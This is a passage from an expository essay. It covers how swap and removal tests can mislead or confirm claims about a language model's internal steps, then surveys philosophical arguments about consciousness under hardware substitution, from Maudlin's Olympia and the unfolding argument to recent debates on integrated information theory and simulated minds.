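An invented example shows how a mapping can exploit this. Let *g* be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and let the verb be plural whenever *n* is above 0. Suppose both sentences start with *n* at −0.5, so both verbs are singular. A mapping that treats *g* + *n* as "gender" gives −1.5 for the man and 0.5 for the woman. Copying the woman's value into the man's sentence, while keeping his *g* − *n* at −0.5, gives *g* = 0 and *n* = 0.5, so the verb becomes plural. The false rule predicts this change, although gender has no effect on the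 verb when the model runs normally.

The researchers trained a mapping of this kind, a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions, on a real language model. It strongly shifted the model's preference from singular to plural verbs. They also proved that such mappings exist whenever two suitable directions exist, and proved a similar theorem with stricter conditions for rotations alone.

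The rule about gender is easy to reject because the model's ordinary sentences contradict it. Their second case is more worrying because the explanation is plausible. The language model Llama 3.1 gets over 99 percent of two-digit additions right, and other researchers had suggested that it adds the ones digits, computes whether to carry a one, and then adds the tens. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 = 29 into 27 + 64 = 91, which needs a carry, should change the second answer to 81.

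Rotations had failed to find such a carry in Llama, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that worked well under swaps. When the researchers varied the model's state within the two dimensions involved, however, they saw the same arrangement as with gender. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and an unrelated direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. The two directions weren't separate in this way in a genuine case, where a verb agrees with the number of its subject.

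They then removed both dimensions from the model's activity. If the model relied on them for carrying, it should have begun to get sums like 27 + 64 wrong. Its accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Language models sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the result is strong evidence against the proposed carry but not proof.

A claim about a network's internal steps should therefore hold up under removal tests as well as swap tests. Jonas and Kording learned little from removing transistors because they had no prediction about what any one transistor was for. In Llama, the claim about the carry implied which sums should go wrong when two dimensions were removed, so removing them was informative.

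## Theories of consciousness and the swapping of hardware (1989–2026)

A theory of consciousness predicts what a system feels, such as whether it has a toothache. Unlike a claim about how a network adds, such a prediction can't be checked from outside. Researchers usually infer what people feel from what they report, but very different hardware could produce the same reports. Since 1989, philosophers and scientists have used imagined hardware swaps to argue that whole families of theories are false or untestable.

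### Maudlin's idle machinery

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that no computational theory of consciousness can be right. He asked how little a machine could do and still count as running a program. He gave no weight to other critics' sense that it was absurd for water pipes or beer cans to feel anything, because he found it just as hard to see how pulses along neurons could produce a toothache.

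The parity checker is a simple illustration of his answer. If the inputs are signal, nothing, signal, signal, the correct reports are odd, odd, even, odd. A music box could give these reports with pins on a drum that switch a lamp on, on, off and on. The drum ignores the signals, so the music box isn't running the parity checker.

The machine is then given a relay for each tick, held still by a catch and already in the state that a parity checker would have reached by then. If the input at some tick isn't the one the drum was made for, a sensor releases that tick's relay, which takes over and stops the drum. The machine now gives the right answer to any four inputs, so it has the counterfactual behavior that Block's bucket lacked. But when the expected inputs arrive, none of the relays moves.

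Maudlin's own machine, Olympia, does the same for a program that supposedly produces an experience. An arm moves along a row of water troughs, which serve as the tape, and fills or empties them in the right order. A chain connects a float in each trough to a stopped copy of Klara, a machine that can run the whole program. On the expected tape, no float rises or falls and every copy of Klara stays still.

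Maudlin then imagined hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, without touching them. The arm moves as before, but Olympia no longer runs the program, because the copies would jam if they had to take over. On a computational theory, Olympia has a toothache until the metal is added, then feels nothing. Rust would have the same effect. Once it makes the chains too weak to release the copies, the theory implies that the toothache stops, though nothing that happens in the machine has changed.

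He concluded that these three claims can't all be true:

- Anything that runs a certain program on a certain tape has the experience.
- Nothing has an experience unless it performs a nontrivial computation.
- Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experience during that period.

A computationalist needs the first claim, and giving up the second would mean that a music box could feel pain. That leaves the third, which a computationalist could try to keep by saying that the metal changes Olympia's activity because it changes what Olympia would have done on another tape. Maudlin answered that if someone removes a pin from a pinball machine and the ball never reaches that spot, other shots would go differently but this one doesn't change.

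Rejecting the third claim also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose a perfect recording shows that every neuron in a person's brain fired the same way on two occasions. A computationalist would have to allow that the person felt nothing the second time, because someone had cut a connection that neither episode used.

That would be very strange, but it is hard to see what experiment could rule it out, since the person would say the same things both times. Maudlin supported the third claim by noting that stimulating parts of the brain produces pains and visual experiences at the moment of stimulation. This is good evidence that changes in activity change experience, but weaker evidence that unused connections make no difference. His better argument is that computationalists rely on a similar intuition when they ask how it could matter if a surgeon replaced neurons one by one with chips that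 passed on the same impulses. That appeal is hard to make for anyone who also thinks an untouched piece of metal can stop a toothache.

Maudlin argued against the universality assumption, and his argument doesn't refute multiple realizability. Nothing he said ruled out a conscious silicon or hydraulic brain, as long as its parts really acted on one another as neurons do.

### Unfolding a network

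Thirty years later, a similar swap challenged theories in which it does matter how a system's parts act on one another. The best known is integrated information theory, which assigns each system a number, Φ (phi), calculated from those effects. According to the theory, a system is conscious if Φ is above zero. Φ is zero in a system without feedback, meaning signals that loop back to the parts they came from. Supporters point out that a practical stand-in for Φ is low in coma and high when people are awake.

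Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, argued that such evidence can't support the theory, because a network without feedback can do anything a network with feedback can.

The parity checker can also be a network of three units. "Either" switches on if at least one of its two inputs is on, and "both" switches on only if both inputs are on. "Odd" switches on if "either" is on and "both" is off. The two inputs are the new signal and the previous value of "odd", which travels back around a loop.

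To unfold the network for four ticks, make four copies of the trio and line them up. Each copy passes its value of "odd" forward to the next copy instead of back to itself:

| Tick | New signal | Previous "odd" | New "odd" | Looped network uses | Unfolded network uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the only trio | trio 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | the same trio | trio 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | the same trio | trio 3 |
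| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the same trio | trio 4 |

The looped and unfolded networks produce identical outputs. The looped network could have a Φ above zero, but the unfolded one can't. The unfolded network also needs 12 units instead of three, and would need 300 units for a hundred ticks.

Doerig and colleagues built their argument on four premises:

1. Scientists rely on physical measurements, including people's reports of what they experience.
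2. For every network with feedback, some network without feedback has the same inputs and outputs.
3. If two systems have the same inputs and outputs, no experiment can tell them apart without measuring what goes on inside.
4. Scientists can't treat brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the start, because they are trying to find out how the two are connected.

Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a person's brain that processes sound with an unfolded implant. The rest of the brain would receive the same impulses as before, and the person would still say that the rain sounded lovely. If supporters of the theory accept that the person still hears the rain consciously, then feedback isn't necessary and the theory is false. If they insist that the person doesn't, their only evidence is the theory itself.

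The swap also works in the other direction, using a method like Anderson's translation and its inverse. Doerig and colleagues insert a device with a high Φ into a network without feedback, then add a second network that undoes the device's effect. The outputs stay the same, while Φ can be made arbitrarily high. With the right device, one could build a machine that reports seeing a cat while the theory implies that it is smelling ham.

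Doerig and colleagues thought that functionalist theories escape this argument. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to other processes. A network without feedback can do this by copying the information from layer to layer, where other networks can read it. They concluded that a scientific theory has to describe consciousness by "what it does, and not how it does it". Critics of computational theories had complained that leaving out the hardware makes a theory untestable, but on this argument a theory becomes untestable when it includes too much of the hardware.

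### Replies from integrated information theory

Defenders of the theory answered that it starts from experience, not behavior. Each of us knows directly that an experience is a unified whole, and the theory is an attempt to work out what a physical system must be like to have such an experience. *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarizes one published defense, which in effect adds the words "except for consciousness" to Doerig and colleagues' conclusions. It also includes the view that it is fair to count what we know about the inside of a human being when comparing a person with a sealed box.

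This is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't enough to derive Φ. The unity of my experience doesn't imply that unity requires feedback. Doerig and colleagues add that the theory's axioms don't determine a single formula for Φ, so supporters would still need experiments to choose between versions.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) extended this argument in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*. They argued that if a machine can report a cat while smelling ham, then consciousness has no influence on reports, and we can't trust what people say about their experience. Since the theory's axioms rest on such reports, they concluded that anyone who accepts the theory has to reject its axioms.

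The fourth premise is easier to attack. Doctors can learn which brain states go with reports of experience in people who can speak, then look for those states in people who can't. Doerig and colleagues accept that measures based on Φ might detect consciousness in human patients, since brains need feedback to fit so much processing into a skull. Measurements of activity can therefore be evidence of consciousness in human brains. Applying the same measure to an unfolded network is harder to justify, because nobody has compared it with reports from any similar system.

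Other critics doubted that the two networks are equivalent. According to *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*, unfolded systems match the originals only when they start from the same conditions and nobody interferes. If "both" breaks just before the third tick and stays off in the looped network, "odd" is on at ticks 3 and 4. In the unfolded network, if "both" breaks only in the third trio, "odd" is on at tick 3 but off at tick 4, because the fourth trio still works. An investigator could therefore tell the networks apart by damaging them.

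Doerig and colleagues had partly anticipated this by counting electrodes and magnetic pulses as extra inputs. A larger network could be built to handle those inputs, but nobody could build one to handle every possible injury. The larger difficulty for the defenders is that damaging the networks helps tell them apart without showing which one is conscious.

*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* also says that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take more than astronomical resources. That would make the experiment impossible in practice, but a small robot would raise the same problem.

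The two sides disagree about how much of a system's structure has to stay the same when its hardware changes, not about whether multiple realizability is true. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that integrated information theory allows consciousness in nonbiological hardware if it has the right network structure.

### Kleiner and Hoel's dilemma

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argued in *Falsification and consciousness* that feedback was only one instance of a much wider problem. In their description of an experiment, a researcher collects two kinds of data. The researcher infers an experience from reports or other behavior, and uses the theory to predict an experience from measurements of the inside of the system, such as a brain scan. If the inferred experience isn't among those the theory predicts, either the theory or the inference is wrong.

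Suppose reports and internal measurements can vary independently. The argument then goes like this:

1. Take any report, such as "I see red", and the internal data from the system that gave it.
2. For some other internal data, the theory must make an incompatible prediction. Otherwise it would never rule anything out.
3. Because the two kinds of data are independent, some possible system has that other internal data and still reports "I see red".
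4. The researcher infers the same experience in both systems, because the reports match. The predictions are incompatible, so at least one of them must be wrong.

This argument applies to every report, so either all the inferences from reports are wrong or the theory is already false. The third step is only a claim that examples exist, but engineers know how to construct them. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* describes the threat as logical rather than empirical.

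A theorist could avoid this by tying predictions strictly to reports, for example by saying that people are conscious of exactly what they can report. The prediction then follows from the report, so the two can never disagree, and researchers would learn nothing by running the experiment. Kleiner and Hoel proved that such a theory is either already false or impossible to refute with any conceivable data.

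They considered whether researchers could avoid the problem by testing theories only on people. They rejected this because it would mean ignoring an animal that acted as if it were in pain whenever a theory implied that it felt nothing. They also thought that the internal data from a person's brain could vary while the person's report stayed the same, especially if an experimenter stimulated the brain.

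A researcher can treat a person's report as strong evidence, an octopus's behavior as weaker evidence, and an unfolded robot's words as weaker still. The theorem, however, depends on trusting matching reports equally, whatever system gives them. This is itself a universality assumption: any system that gives these reports has this experience. Someone who rejects this assumption can keep a theory that the substitute would otherwise refute, but needs a reason independent of that theory to trust reports from some hardware more than others.

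### Two tollbooths

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, made the dilemma concrete with a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The booth needs eight states, one for each number of quarters it might have received since the barrier last rose. Three binary digits are enough to store them, and Hanson and Walker assigned the digits in two ways:

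| Quarters so far | Circuit with feedback | Circuit without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 000 |
| 1 | 110 | 100 |
| 2 | 010 | 010 |
| 3 | 101 | 110 |
| 4 | 111 | 001 |
| 5 | 011 | 101 |
| 6 | 001 | 011 |
| 7 | 100 | 111 |

After the eighth quarter, both circuits return to 000 and the barrier rises.

In the right-hand circuit, the first digit flips at every quarter, so it is a parity checker. The second digit flips if the first was 1, and the third flips if the first two were both 1, so later digits never affect earlier ones.

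In the left-hand circuit, the first and third digits influence each other. Changing the third digit can change the next value of the first, since 010 leads to 101 but 011 leads to 001. Changing the first can also change the next value of the third, since 101 leads to 111 but 001 leads to 100. Hanson and Walker calculated that Φ is above zero in every state of this circuit and zero in every state of the other.

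The example improves on the unfolded network because both of its circuits use three digits, so size and memory can't explain the difference between them. Such a match isn't always possible, since removing feedback makes most systems larger.

If a researcher infers consciousness from the eight states and the barrier, the two tollbooths must be equally conscious, and integrated information theory is false. The researcher could instead infer it from the digits, but the tollbooths differ only in which digits stand for which state. The only reason to think that this difference affects experience is the theory itself, so both the prediction and the evidence for it would come from the theory.

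Some computational theories of consciousness face the same dilemma as integrated information theory. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts keeps the claim that a brain runs *T* from being trivial, but it also means that the two tollbooths run different computations. A theory that makes consciousness depend on computation in this sense could therefore predict different experiences for systems that behave alike.

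According to Hanson and Walker, a theory escapes if its predictions change only when the evidence for consciousness changes. Their example was group complexity, a measure that removes all feedback from a system and then counts certain basic operations, so it gives the two tollbooths the same score. The measure could still fail a test, for instance if it went up when an animal fell asleep. They believed it was testable, not that it was a good theory of consciousness.

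### Can functionalism escape both horns?

Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, replied that Kleiner and Hoel had defined independence in a way that assumed their conclusion. Changing a system's internals while its reports stay the same doesn't refute a theory unless the theory's prediction changes too. If a theory is about the tollbooth's eight states, its prediction stays the same when an engineer switches from one set of digits to the other.

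Ganesh proved that no substitution can refute a functionalist theory of this kind. If a substitute gives the same outputs as the original for all inputs, then on his definition each of its states has an equivalent state in the original. The theory's predictions depend only on which states are equivalent, so they are the same for both systems.

The proof works, but much of the result comes from the definition. It implies that Chalmers's two machines that print zero share their functional states, although only one tests for primes and functionalists had wanted to tell them apart. Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma later made this point precise by proving that if two systems have the same complete input-output behavior, the functional structures defined by that behavior are also the same. Ganesh's theories are immune to substitution because they give up much of what separates functionalism from behaviorism.

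That brings these theories close to the other horn of the dilemma, on which nothing can refute them. Ganesh argued that they don't reach it, because an output usually doesn't reveal the state that produced it. The tollbooth's barrier, for example, is down in seven of its eight states. He compared this with a thermometer, which gives the same reading for countless arrangements of molecules without anyone concluding that theories of temperature are untestable. Kleiner and Hoel had argued that temperature is different because physicists can measure it separately from the motion of the molecules. Ganesh replied that a thermometer's reading also depends on the physical system it measures.

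He was right about a single output. A theory might predict from brain measurements that a person who says nothing for a minute is in pain. If the person later denies having been in pain, that counts against the theory. But a full list of what the person would do in every situation fixes the functional states completely, and the theory can't contradict that list. So these theories are testable only because researchers have a small sample of behavior and the theories predict the rest.

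*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) raises the same dilemma for computational theories, including ones that might apply to language models. It replaces the original program with the shortest one that computes the same function. If a theory's prediction changes, as it may when the theory depends on the steps between input and output, the substitution refutes the theory. If the prediction never changes because the theory ignores those steps, the paper calls the theory trivial.

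### Which part of the claim is in dispute?

Someone who thinks that a computer could be conscious is committed to three claims, and each could be false even if the others are true. A program must be able to do what a conscious brain does, a real machine must be able to run it with the time and memory available, and the move to new hardware must preserve the functions on which consciousness depends. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* classifies 14 objections, which can be sorted by the claim they threaten:

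| Claim | Examples of objections | What could count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | consciousness requires an ability that no Turing machine has | a well-tested physical theory on which brains do something uncomputable |
| Tractability | the computation is too complex to run in practice | proof that the required steps or memory grow too fast |
| Preservation of function | consciousness depends on analog processing, electromagnetic fields or biology | unclear, because a substitute might give the same reports |

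Scientists can investigate computability and tractability without deciding which systems are conscious. Preservation is harder, because they first have to know which functions matter.

The paper sorts objections by level, from inputs and outputs to algorithms to physical structure, and by strength. Some reject computational functionalism but leave open whether a digital computer could be conscious. Others say that the right structure would be difficult or impossible to build in a digital machine. The distinction matters because someone can believe that consciousness is computation but deny it to digital computers if the computation has to be analog, or reject computational functionalism but accept that a computer could be conscious if its hardware has the right physical arrangement.

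### Maps and metabolism

The third claim has drawn the most recent criticism. Alexander Lerchner introduced the phrase "abstraction fallacy" in a 2026 paper subtitled "Why AI can simulate but not instantiate consciousness". *From Maps to Metabolism* describes the fallacy as treating an abstract description of a physical process as if it were the process. On Lerchner's view, a physical system computes only relative to a "mapmaker" who decides which of its states count as which symbols.

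Lerchner argues that giving the computer a body doesn't help. A robot's sensors turn light and pressure into voltages, and a converter that people have calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. The program works only with these numbers, so it is as cut off from the world as it was without sensors.

*From Maps to Metabolism* traces these ideas back to Alfred Korzybski, who wrote in 1933 that the map is not the territory, and to Searle, who pointed out that nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. It also rejects Piccinini's answer that computation belongs to physical mechanisms, because someone still has to choose the boundaries of the mechanism and group its states. The paper argues that consciousness depends on physical processes that organize and maintain themselves through metabolism. Neither the paper nor Lerchner rules out artificial consciousness, but both argue that it would require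 the right physical processes, not just the right program.

The argument about mapmakers has some merit, since Shagrir's gate can be AND or OR depending on where someone draws the line. But requiring metabolism doesn't make consciousness any easier to test. A machine without metabolism might give the same reports as a person. If the critics accept that the machine is conscious, their theory is false. If they say it can't be conscious because it has no metabolism, they are in the same position as someone who denies that the unfolded implant is conscious. To make consciousness easier to test, they would have to name something that metabolism contributes to what a conscious creature can do.

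### The defense of simulated minds

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) answer the comparison of simulated minds to simulated storms. A simulated storm leaves people dry because being wet depends on water, but it doesn't follow that consciousness depends on neurons in the same way. Some things do survive simulation. For example, a laptop that simulates an adding machine really adds.

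They still hold that an observer's labels can't make anything conscious, and that what matters is a system's own causal organization. In earlier work, they defined a system's functional states by everything it would do in response to every possible series of inputs. On that definition, a giant lookup table, which stores an answer for every history, had the same structure as a brain with the same behavior. They now think this leaves out too much. Their new definition covers how each relevant change inside or outside the system would affect each relevant internal reading, such as how disturbing a memory would change a person's confidence a moment later. A lookup table that gives the same answers as a brain would usually not match the brain's structure on this definition.

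Their main conclusion is that if consciousness depends on this kind of causal organization, any system with the same organization has the same conscious properties, including one that people would call a simulation. Anyone who denies that such a simulation is conscious should say which relevant structure it lacks.

That is a fair demand, and supporters of integrated information theory have tried to meet it. In 2024 Findlay and others argued that an ordinary computer can reproduce everything another system does without having the same cause-and-effect structure in its hardware. Kanai and Ma can reply that this structure isn't the one that matters, but they need evidence for that. Their definition also depends on what happens inside the system, so it lacks the protection that Ganesh's theories have. It distinguishes a brain from a lookup table that gives the same reports, so on Kleiner and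 Hoel's argument, a substitution could refute a theory of consciousness built on it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* tries to measure how much such disagreements matter. It describes systems at five levels: behavior, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its surroundings. Its model combines evidence at each level with a person's confidence that consciousness depends on that level. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. These figures are meant to illustrate how sensitive the answer is to those assumptions and don't establish a range. Disagreement about which level matters accounts for as much of the gap as disagreement about how to read the evidence, and further measurements of the language model wouldn't settle which level to choose.
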